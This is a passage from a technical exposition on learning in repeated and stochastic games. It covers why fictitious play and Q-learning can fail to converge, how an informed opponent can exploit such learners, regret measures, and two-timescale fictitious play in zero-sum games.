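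A shorter memory makes the problem more common. Suppose that matching on A gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, matching on B reverses these payoffs, and failing to match gives both players 0. Each player counts only the opponent's last three actions. Player 1 then plays A if it remembers at least one A from player 2, and player 2 plays B if it remembers at least one B from player 1. They can end up repeating three rounds of A against B and one round of B against A forever. Both then get 0, although each could guarantee itself an average of 0.75 per round by playing its favourite action a quarter of the time. Sela and Herreiner show that similar games exist for every finite memory length, and that the pattern survives small changes to the payoffs.

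Players who remember every round can also fail to settle in larger coordination games. Foster and Young (1995), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, built a game with eight actions, six of which form three pairs of variants. The players miscoordinate on the two variants of one pair, then move to the next pair and do the same. They earn 6 per round where coordination would pay 24. The first three of these stretches last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before, so the frequencies of their actions never converge. Foster and Young regard the example as a knife-edge case. If players forget old rounds and reply to a random sample of at most half of what they remember, they eventually coordinate with probability one. The random sampling matters, since forgetting alone did not help in the smaller game.

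### A cycle across two states

These failures occur only with more than two actions, special numbers or short memories. When each player has two actions and the game has one state, fictitious play usually converges. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that it converges under a particular rule for breaking ties between equally good actions. Monderer and Sela later found a two-by-two game in which another rule prevents convergence, but this game is degenerate, meaning that at least one player is indifferent between its two actions against one of the opponent's actions. Monderer and Sela report that the tie-breaking rule does not matter in games without such indifference.

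The result no longer holds with a second state. *Fictitious play in stochastic games* (Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman, 2007) gives the following game, where each cell shows player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right | Chance that the next state is 1 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 1 | 0.1 |
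| 2 | Top | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Bottom | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | 0.1 |

Player 2 earns 1 by playing left against top or right against bottom. Player 1 alone controls the transitions between states. Both players try to maximize their undiscounted long-run average payoff.

A plan is a choice of action for each state. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that player 2 plays left in states 1 and 2. Player 1's four plans then have these long-run averages:

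| Player 1's plan (state 1, state 2) | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Top, top | $3.8-1.8x-0.2y$ |
| Top, bottom | $4-x-y$ |
| Bottom, bottom | $4.3-0.7x-1.8y$ |
| Bottom, top | $4.5-3.5x-y$ |

All four have equal value only at $x=0.2$ and $y=0.45$, where each is worth 3.35. Player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 plays top with probability $1/2$ in both states. Together, these probabilities form the game's only stationary equilibrium.

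In the learning process, each player repeatedly chooses the plan that is best against the average of the other's past plans. They start with top and left in both states. Player 1 then goes through its plans in the order of the table and returns to the first. Player 2 wants to match, so it follows player 1 into each plan after a delay:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan when player 1 adopts it | Player 2's plan later |
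|---|---|---|
| Top, top | Right, left | Left, left |
| Top, bottom | Left, left | Left, right |
| Bottom, bottom | Left, right | Right, right |
| Bottom, top | Right, right | Right, left |

Once player 2 has followed, its record gradually shifts until another plan is better for player 1, and player 1 moves on.

Player 1 keeps returning to all four plans, so player 2's frequencies could converge only to a point where all four are best replies. That point is the equilibrium. To rule it out, Schoenmakers and colleagues study a simplified path on which player 2 copies each new plan at once. Suppose that when player 1 switches from "top, bottom" to "bottom, bottom", the frequency $x$ is above its equilibrium value by $\varepsilon$. Their formulas simplify to a rule for the distance one full circuit later:

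$$\varepsilon'=\frac{225\,\varepsilon}{1+380\,\varepsilon}.$$

A path that starts 0.001 from the equilibrium is 0.163 away after one circuit and 0.583 after two. The distance then approaches 0.589 as the path spirals out towards a closed loop. In the actual process, player 2 copies late, which carries the frequencies even further out. They start outside the loop and can never cross it, so they never reach the equilibrium inside it.

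The cycle comes from the link between the two states, and neither would cause it alone. In state 2, bottom earns player 1 two more than top whatever player 2 does, and in state 1 both players want to match. But playing top in state 2, which gives up 2 now, usually leads to state 1, where player 1 might earn 7. If player 2 always plays right, for instance, playing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2 averages 4.5, while playing bottom in both averages 4.3. So the best action in one state depends on what player 2 does in both, and player 1 is choosing among four plans instead of two actions.

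The game is also about as simple as a stochastic game with two states can be. It has one stationary equilibrium, play keeps visiting both states, and only one player affects the transitions. However, Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that their process does not correspond to any actual play of the game. The players revise whole plans, whereas the learner described earlier acts in one state at a time, discounts future payoffs and updates Q-values slowly. The example therefore does not prove that such a learner would cycle here, but it does show that a unique stationary equilibrium is not enough for convergence. Later work has found classes of stochastic games where convergence is guaranteed.

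### When Q-values do not determine the strategy

Some methods try to avoid beliefs about the opponent by learning the Q-function and computing equilibrium strategies from it. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that this cannot work in general. In its example, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The player choosing can keep the game in the current state or move it to the other, and the discount factor is 0.75.

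| State and who chooses | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| State 1, player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too, because it earns 3 each time the game comes back. But if player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep. Player 2 then prefers to keep too, which makes player 1 prefer to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, therefore, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

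In this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to the player who chooses, so the Q-values show that the player is indifferent but not how often it should send. If player 1 instead earns 0.25 rather than 0 when it sends, and 3.25 rather than 3 when player 2 keeps, every equilibrium Q-value stays the same, but player 2 must now send with probability 1/2. A method that uses only the Q-values therefore cannot find the right probabilities for both games. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but different equilibrium probabilities. They note that storing separate values for the states might avoid the problem, since those differ between the two games. A fictitious player also keeps separate beliefs about strategy, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

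What value iteration does find in these games is a cyclic equilibrium. This is a finite list of stationary strategies that the players use in order and then repeat, such that nobody can gain by deviating at any stage. Unlike tit-for-tat, the cycle continues on schedule whatever anyone does. Working backwards from all values equal to zero gives this five-stage cycle for the original game:

| Stage | Player 1, in state 1 | Player 2, in state 2 |
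|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

At every stage of the cycle, the player about to choose expects more than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium. But these Markov strategies depend on the date, so a stationary model of them is wrong even though both players are in equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has seen player 2 send on two visits in five and treats this as a fixed probability of 0.4. Its best reply is then to send every time, although keeping is better at three of the five stages.

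Zinkevich and colleagues also generated games at random. In games where the players take turns, value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps (or a single stationary strategy) in 99.99% of cases. When both players moved at once, in 26% of the largest games no method tested found a stationary equilibrium, while one method found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the theorem alongside a later result that even weaker forms of stationary equilibrium are computationally hard to find in general.

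A finite stochastic game with discounting always has a stationary equilibrium, but one without discounting may not. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) describe a three-player stochastic game whose only equilibria are cyclic Markov strategies, and in which no stationary strategies come arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

### Early experiments with independent learners

By the 1990s, experimenters were comparing independent learners with better-informed ones. Tan (1993) simulated hunters learning to catch prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Some learned independently by Q-learning, while others shared their observations, their experience or what they had learned. When catching the prey took two hunters, those that shared could eventually perform much better than independent hunters, although they sometimes learned more slowly at first.

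Claus and Boutilier (1998) compared independent Q-learners with learners that also tracked the other's actions, much as a fictitious player does. Both players received the same payoff. One of their games, the climbing game, has these payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the players begin by choosing at random, row 1 averages about −6.3 and row 3 about 1.7, so the row player learns to prefer row 3. For similar reasons, the column player learns to prefer column 3. Together these choices give both players 5. The row player can raise this to 6 by moving to row 2, and the column player can then raise it to 7. They stay there because if either player tries its first action alone, both receive −30. Neither kind of learner reliably reached 11 in the experiments.

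This is a different failure from Shapley's. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in every one-state game with identical payoffs, but the equilibrium it reaches may be a poor one. Later experimenters replaced the small tables of values with neural networks, as in the StarCraft experiments described earlier.

### Ties and the speed of convergence

Zero-sum games are the classic case in which fictitious play works. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria, however the players break ties. But they need not approach any one equilibrium in that set. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example with these payoffs to player 1:

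| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 2's equilibrium strategy is column 3, and player 1 may play row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's frequency of row 1 is strictly inside that range, player 2 plays column 3. Both rows give player 1 the same payoff against column 3, so player 1 has no reason to change. Player 1 keeps playing one row until the frequency leaves the range, then player 2 switches to another column and the frequency reverses direction. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can make player 1's frequencies converge in such games if play starts without prior beliefs.

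Convergence can also be slow. Researchers measure its speed by how fast the duality gap shrinks. This gap is the players' combined overestimate of their payoffs, as in the earlier matching-pennies calculation. Robinson's argument implies that after $t$ rounds the gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. With ten actions each, halving that bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Karlin conjectured a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, at which halving the bound would take four times as many rounds.

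In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan found a game with $n$ actions per player where convergence can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$, but only if the players break ties in an especially unhelpful way. With a fixed order for breaking ties, the same game converges at Karlin's rate. Wang showed that slow convergence doesn't depend on ties, using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and converges at a rate of $t^{-1/3}$. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players spend a long stretch in one copy before moving to the next, and the payoffs linking the copies make each stretch cancel some of the progress from the others.

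*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends this to every rate $t^{-1/k}$ with $k\ge 2$, using $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and again no ties after the first round. With 20 actions, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 actions, 256 times as many. By contrast, the continuous-time version of fictitious play always converges at rate $1/t$, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. So even in zero-sum games with one state, where the stationary model eventually leads to equilibrium, no single power of $t$ describes how quickly the players' overestimates disappear.

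## What a more sophisticated opponent can take

An opponent who understands the learner can deliberately change its behaviour, as the learners in these cycles do to each other by accident. A learner that assumes a stationary opponent uses a fixed rule to choose its next action from the record of play. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the record can predict that action, and can choose her own actions for their effect on the record.

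In matching pennies, a sophisticated opponent can beat a learner that uses fictitious play in every round. The learner wins when the pennies match, so it shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often. If she knows this, and knows how the learner opens and breaks ties, she can show the other side every time. Her counts of heads and tails never differ by more than one, so the learner's model predicts that it will roughly break even. It loses every round instead, whereas tossing a coin would have earned it zero on average.

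### Steering a Q-learner

A Q-learner that randomises is harder to predict, but an opponent can still steer it. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, work out how much she can gain in games with one state. Their learner uses the earlier Q-learning rule with a fixed step size $\alpha$, but its estimate $q(a^1)$ for each action covers only the current payoff. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q(a^1)/\tau}$. It nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate when the temperature $\tau$ is low, and explores more as $\tau$ rises.

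An opponent who knows the payoffs, $\alpha$, $\tau$ and the starting values, and sees every action, can track the learner's estimates exactly without seeing them. Nothing else about the past affects what the learner will do next, so she faces an MDP whose state is the learner's list of estimates. Her reward is her expected payoff against the learner's current action probabilities, and the learner's update rule gives the transitions. Several informed players face a stochastic game with the same state.

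She can use this in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let $\alpha=0.05$, and suppose the learner initially values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1 and always takes the action with the higher estimate. She defects whenever doing so will leave the learner's estimate for cooperating above 1, and cooperates otherwise. The learner cooperates throughout. After a long initial run of defections, she settles into cooperating in 5 of every 14 rounds, which earns her about 4.3 per round and the learner about 1.07, just enough to keep it from switching.

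The scheme depends on the learner rarely experimenting. If the learner defected once while she was cooperating, it would earn 5, its estimate for defecting would rise to 1.2, and it would start to defect. At a temperature of 0.01, which Arslantas and colleagues use, a learner picks the action with the lower estimate only about once in 22,000 rounds when the two estimates differ by 0.1.

To solve the MDP, they divide the range of each estimate into 100 intervals, or 20 when there are two Q-learners, and use dynamic programming with a discount factor of 0.8. The table compares the informed player's payoff with what it would earn by using Q-learning too.

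| Game | Payoff with Q-learning | Payoff when steering | Effect on the Q-learners |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.104 | 0.205 | Often cooperate against defection |
| Two-player zero-sum game, four actions each | 0.447 | 0.534 | Lose what the informed player gains |
| Three players with shared interests | 0.159 | 0.240 | Each gains as much as the informed player |
| Three players, informed player against two Q-learners | −0.147 | −0.081 | Each falls from 0.147 to 0.081 |

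In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time, but cooperation fell to 60% when one player steered the other. Arslantas and colleagues suggest that the risk of being steered could deter firms from using Q-learning in the hope of tacit collusion. When the players shared interests, however, the informed player led the others to better outcomes than they found by themselves.

A further experiment set two players with opposite payoffs alongside a Q-learner with payoffs of its own. When one of the two began to steer, its payoff rose from 0.364 to 0.4995. When its rival also began to steer, the first player's payoff rose again, to 0.509. This could not happen with exact solutions, because a rival that plays optimally cannot be easier to beat than one that uses Q-learning. The rise is probably due to the coarser grid of 20 intervals used when only one player steered. The theoretical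 error bound is too loose to help here. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions and 100 intervals, it is about 177, while no strategy can be worth more than 5, so the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

In a stochastic game, the learner has an estimate for every action in every state, so a grid over those estimates soon becomes too large to use. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker and a defender of three linked computer assets. Each asset is either compromised or not, which gives eight states. The defender uses Q-learning, and the attacker's problem includes 36 of the defender's Q-values. Dividing each Q-value's range into 100 intervals would produce $10^{72}$ cells, so the attacker uses a neural network to approximate the value of each situation.

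This attacker earned more reward than a Q-learning attacker, and more than an attacker that knew the defender's Q-values exactly but maximised only the immediate reward. Predicting the defender's next move therefore accounts for only part of the gain. The rest comes from planning ahead, including for what the defender will learn. When the defender explored more, the attacker's reward rose, but its advantage over a Q-learning attacker shrank.

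### The Stackelberg value

An opponent can often gain without tracking any estimates. One example is the earlier game from Fudenberg and Kreps, but with the learner choosing the column and the informed opponent choosing the row. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In equilibrium she earns 2 and the learner earns 1. As before, she can raise these payoffs to 3 and 2 by always playing row 1, so both gain. But column 2 remains the learner's best reply as long as she plays row 1 more than a third of the time. If she plays it only slightly more often than that, she earns nearly 3.67 and the learner earns about 0.67, less than in equilibrium. Whether the learner benefits therefore depends on how often she plays row 1.

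The limit of 3.67 is her Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a mixed strategy when the other replies optimally and breaks ties in her favour. To find it, she solves a linear program for each of the learner's actions, which gives her best mixture among those that make that action a best reply. According to Arslantas and colleagues, Vundurthy and colleagues used this method in 2023 against players who use fictitious play, then ordered the informed player's actions in a sequence that matched the mixture's frequencies.

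A more sophisticated opponent can also get the Stackelberg value against a large class of randomising learners, called no-regret learners. A no-regret learner keeps its external regret, the shortfall against the best fixed action, small relative to the number of rounds $T$ whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play does not guarantee this, since in matching pennies it can lose every round when always playing either side would have broken even. Several randomised rules do, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well.

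Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an informed player can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. She plays her Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best. Every other reply then gives the learner a lower expected payoff by at least some fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose them in only a vanishing share of rounds.

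She can do this by playing one fixed strategy in every round, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out. The learner's stationary model is then correct, and the learner is exploited only because it lets her choose which stationary strategy it faces. The guarantee can fail when there are two or more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners and proves a different guarantee, based on learners that reply with a correlated equilibrium, in which their actions may be linked.

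She can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing her play over time. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where 0.01 stands for a very small payoff. She chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her Stackelberg value is 0. She gains from Right only when she plays Bottom, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Now suppose she plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. The learner picks whichever action would have earned it the most so far. In the first half that is Left, and she earns nothing. By round 500, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. After about five rounds of Bottom, Left loses its lead over Right, while Middle needs all 500 to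 catch up. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half, and she earns about 990.

The learner has almost no external regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds. But whenever it played Right in the second half, Middle would have earned it 1. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake, because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can beat her Stackelberg value by at most a vanishing amount per round if the learner has no swap regret, or if it is a no-regret learner that either has only two actions or plays a constant-sum game.

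### The Big Match

A learner in a one-state game can recover from a mistake by changing its rule, but in a stochastic game one mistake can do permanent harm. The standard example is the Big Match, a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses the row. The table gives its payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 at this and every later stage | 0 at this and every later stage |
| Bottom | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

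Suppose the opponent plays Left with a fixed probability $\ell$. Playing Top at once earns an average of $\ell$ per stage, and playing Bottom for ever earns $1-\ell$. If the learner tosses a coin between Top and Bottom at the first stage and plays Bottom from then on, it earns

$$\tfrac12\,\ell+\tfrac12\,(1-\ell)=\tfrac12$$

whatever $\ell$ is. It can guarantee a half against every stationary opponent without observing anything.

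Suppose the opponent plays Right once and Left ever after. The learner gets 0 forever if the coin chose Top, or 1 once and then 0 forever if it chose Bottom. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average payoff is 0.005. The opponent's strategy depends only on the date, not on anything the learner does.

A learner that estimates $\ell$ by counting can do even worse. Suppose it starts undecided and plays Bottom first. The opponent plays Left, so the learner gets 0 and now estimates that Left is more likely than Right. The learner then plays Top, the opponent plays Right, and the learner gets 0 forever.

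A learner that knows the discount factor could have protected itself by playing Top with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at every stage, about 1% when $\gamma=0.99$, which guarantees an average of a half against any opponent. But a learner that trusts the stationary model has no reason to prefer this to the single coin toss, since both earn a half against every stationary opponent.

The problem is much harder if one strategy has to work for every discount factor close to 1. In *Playing against a stationary opponent*, Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) recall that such strategies exist for the Big Match against an unrestricted opponent, but depend on her past play in complex ways. No Markov strategy works, nor does any strategy that a finite-state machine could carry out. They ask how much simpler the strategy can be when the opponent is stationary.

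In one class of games, the state changes at most once, and it can change only when each player picks from a particular subset of its actions. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that in these games the learner can get as close as it likes to the value of the game with a far simpler machine, which has only two internal states. The learner repeats one mixed action for a random length of time, then switches permanently to another, regardless of what either player does.

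Even here, a rule based on the date may not be enough. Add a third column to the Big Match that pays 1/2 in either row and never ends the game. If the opponent plays Left and the new column with equal probability, the single coin toss earns a patient learner only 0.4375, because Top may meet the new column and fail to end the game. The learner can instead toss a coin at every stage, playing Top until it first comes up Bottom and Bottom from then on. This earns a patient learner 1/2 against every stationary opponent. The learner has to remember whether the coin has come up Bottom, and Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that no Markov strategy can do as well.

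The simplification does not extend much further. They construct another game in which the state changes at most once and the value is 1/2. In this game, any strategy that ignores the opponent's actions can earn as little as 1/3 against some stationary opponent. So a learner may need to watch the opponent's actions closely even when it correctly assumes that she is stationary.

### What regret measures

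External regret extends to stochastic games that the players repeat in episodes of $H$ stages. Let $U(\pi,\mu)$ be the learner's expected payoff in an episode when it uses strategy $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\mu$. If she chooses her strategy by a response rule, $\mu_k=f_k(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)$, the learner's external regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[U(\pi,\mu_k)-U(\pi_k,\mu_k)\big],$$

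and its policy regret is

$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[U(\pi,f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi))-U(\pi_k,\mu_k)\big].$$

The only difference is that policy regret lets the opponent respond to $\pi$, so it also counts the cost of influence error.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use a very simple opponent to show how external regret and policy regret differ. The learner chooses A or B in each round. If it chooses A first, the opponent sets the reward for both actions to 0 in every later round, and if it chooses B first, the opponent sets both to 1. A learner that starts with A has no external regret, since B would have earned no more in any later round, but its policy regret grows by 1 per round. Randomising does not help, because the learner must start with one of the two actions at least half the time, and the opponent can choose that action as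 the one that leads to rewards of 0. No algorithm can therefore guarantee low policy regret against every opponent.

Arora and colleagues add that a learner can lower its external regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad. They also describe an opponent aimed at EXP3, a popular no-regret algorithm for learners that see only their own payoffs. The opponent copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives that action. EXP3 then has a constant average loss, although any fixed action would have averaged a loss close to zero.

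If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of more than $m$ rounds and learn from the batch averages. For an algorithm with external regret of order $\sqrt T$, the best batches last about $T^{1/3}$ rounds and give a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would mean batches of 100 rounds and a policy regret of 10,000, compared with an external regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm.

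These results compare the learner with a single repeated action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* allows comparisons with strategies that depend on history and change over time. It proves that regret against these strategies can stay low only if both players have limited memory and the comparison strategy changes by a limited amount.

### Learning against an opponent who adapts

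If the opponent uses the same Markov strategy in every episode, the learner faces an MDP and can learn a best reply efficiently. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that finding a best reply is at least as hard as learning parity with noise if the opponent's fixed strategy can depend on the history of the episode. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parity with noise, and the result holds even with two states and two actions per player.

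Other lower bounds come from limited data and hold however much computing power the learner has. The main ones are in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020), *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) and *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*. In each case, there is a game and an opponent of the given kind for which the learner's regret is at least of the order in the last column.

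| Source | Does the learner see her actions? | Opponent | Regret | At least of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | No | Can change her Markov strategy every episode | External | $\min(\sqrt{2^H K},K)$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Keeps one history-dependent strategy | External | $\min(K,2^H)$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Picks one of $H$ Markov strategies at random each episode | External | $\min(K,2^H)/H$ |
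| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Yes | Remembers all the learner's past strategies | Policy | $K$ |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Yes | Responds to the learner's current strategy by a fixed rule | Policy | $\min(K,\text{number of learner strategies})$ |

With episodes of 30 stages, $2^H$ is over a billion. Tian and colleagues prove their bound using a game that works like a combination lock. The learner earns the high payoff only if it picks the right one of two options at every stage. The opponent rescrambles the states in each episode, so the learner can't tell from what it sees along the way whether its choices so far were right.

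In the game of Liu and colleagues, the learner sees the opponent's actions, but these determine the next state. The opponent remembers the whole episode, so she can make the game behave like an environment with a hidden state, and some such environments take exponentially long to learn. The learner struggles because it sees her actions but not her strategy. If she reveals her strategy after each episode, the learner can keep its external regret against the best Markov strategy to order $\sqrt K$, although the computation may still be intractable.

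Revealing her strategy does not help with policy regret in the same way, because policy regret depends on how she would have responded to strategies the learner did not use. In the worst case, her response to one strategy gives the learner no information about her response to another that is almost identical, so the learner has to try them all. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* therefore adds a condition called consistency: if two of the learner's strategies agree at some state and stage, her responses there must agree too. Policy regret of order $\sqrt K$ is then possible if her memory is also bounded and her response rule is fixed.

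The paper argues that consistency is natural for an opponent who pursues her own interests. That is doubtful in a stochastic game, where a player's best action in one state can depend on what the other player does in another state, as it did in the two-state game of Schoenmakers and colleagues. The guarantee still holds under small violations of consistency, but with an added loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

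In a zero-sum game, the learner can avoid these difficulties by aiming only for the value of the game and not trying to exploit a weak opponent. Tian and colleagues achieve regret of order $K^{2/3}$ against this benchmark without seeing the opponent's actions. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, achieve order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ stages of continuous play against any history-dependent opponent. They assume that the learner can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time, whatever stationary strategy the opponent uses, an assumption that rules out the Big Match. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proposes a benchmark that also rewards the learner for exploiting an opponent who is fixed or nearly so.

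### How much the opponent has to know

One objection is that real opponents rarely know how a learner learns. This objection is strongest against the Q-learning results. Arslantas and colleagues give their informed player complete knowledge to set a benchmark for less capable players, and they do not test what happens if she has the wrong learning rate, temperature or payoffs.

The opponent needs to know less for the other results. To get the Stackelberg value, she must know the learner's payoffs and that it has low regret, but not which algorithm it uses. To beat that value in the three-column game, she must also know that the learner favours actions with high total past payoffs, and roughly how long the game will last. Deng and colleagues stress that the same plan works against every learner of this type. In the Big Match, she only has to guess that the learner will toss its coin once and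 then stop.

The learner's payoffs may be harder to find out. In a zero-sum game the opponent knows them, since they are the reverse of her own, but if that game has only one state, a no-regret learner loses at most a vanishing amount per round relative to the game's value. A learner using fictitious play has no such protection, as matching pennies showed. In games that are not zero-sum, she would have to infer the learner's payoffs from its behaviour.

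The hardness results also apply to the more sophisticated opponent. If she does not know the learner's rule, and the learner's play depends on history, then in the worst case she could not learn to exploit it in any reasonable time. But widely used learning rules are far from the worst case. In a one-state game, for example, if she suspects that the learner uses Q-learning with payoffs and starting values she knows, she only has to estimate its learning rate and temperature.

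## Convergence when payoffs are learned more slowly than strategies

The opponents that exploited the learner in the previous section did not use the learner's own learning rule. When both players use fictitious play in a zero-sum stochastic game, their beliefs can converge to an equilibrium, even though each player wrongly assumes the other is stationary. Sayin and colleagues proved this for two-timescale fictitious play, in which players update their Q-values more slowly than their beliefs about each other's strategies.

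### The two updates

Suppose that the game is in state $s$ at stage $k$, after $c$ earlier visits to that state. Player 1 then does three things:

1. It plays an action that maximises $\sum_{a^2}\hat\pi^2_k(a^2\mid s)\,\hat Q^1_k(s,a^1,a^2)$, breaking ties in any way.
2. It sees player 2's action and moves its belief about her strategy in this state towards that action, with step size $\alpha_c$.

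3. It revises its Q-value for every joint action $a$ in this state:

$$\hat Q^1_{k+1}(s,a)=\hat Q^1_k(s,a)+\beta_c\Big(r^1(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v^1_k(s')-\hat Q^1_k(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $\hat v^1_k(s')$ is what player 1 expects from its best action in state $s'$, given its current beliefs. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Neither player changes its beliefs about the other states or needs to know that the game is zero-sum.

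The step sizes have to meet three conditions. Both must tend to zero, so that the beliefs can settle. Each must add up to infinity over all visits, so that a player can recover from any starting belief. And the ratio $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ must tend to zero, which makes the Q-values the slower of the two. In their simulations, Sayin and colleagues used $\alpha_c=(c+1)^{-0.51}$ and $\beta_c=1/(c+1)$:

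| Visit to the state | Strategy step $\alpha_c$ | Q-value step $\beta_c$ | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100th | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10,000th | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.00087 | 0.000001 | 0.0011 |

These strategy steps give more weight to recent actions. A player who believed the opponent was stationary would weigh all observations equally, with $\alpha_c=1/(c+1)$. The theorem also allows this if the Q-value steps shrink faster, for example $\beta_c=1/((c+2)\ln(c+2))$, but the ratio of the Q-value step to the strategy step then falls very slowly. After a million visits, it is still about 7%.

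### Why slow Q-values help

In a zero-sum game with one state, fictitious play converges because the payoffs stay fixed. In a stochastic game, the payoffs in each auxiliary game are Q-values, which change as the players learn about other states. If the Q-values changed as fast as the players' beliefs about strategy, each auxiliary game would keep changing while the players were still learning how their opponents play it.

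With the step sizes in the table, the 110 visits before the 10,000th make up about 63% of a player's belief about the other's strategy. Over the same visits, the Q-values move only about 1% of the way to their targets. The belief can therefore change almost completely while the payoffs barely change, so the players are in effect repeating one fixed game in each state. Ozdaglar and colleagues compare this to evolutionary models in which people's preferences change more slowly than their choices. Tesauro's Hyper-Q (2003), an earlier method with similar updates, used a single learning speed and had no convergence guarantee.

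Some methods do the opposite, estimating values quickly and changing strategies slowly. Ozdaglar and colleagues mention one, a 2018 algorithm by Pérolat and others, but its guarantee covers only games that visit each state at most once.

### The proof for zero-sum games

The proof first separates the states. Each change in the Q-values is about $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ times the size of a strategy step, and this ratio tends to zero. So in the long run, the beliefs in each state behave as if the Q-values there were constant and the other states did not exist. The proof approximates the path of these beliefs by a continuous one, on which each belief moves towards the other player's current best reply.

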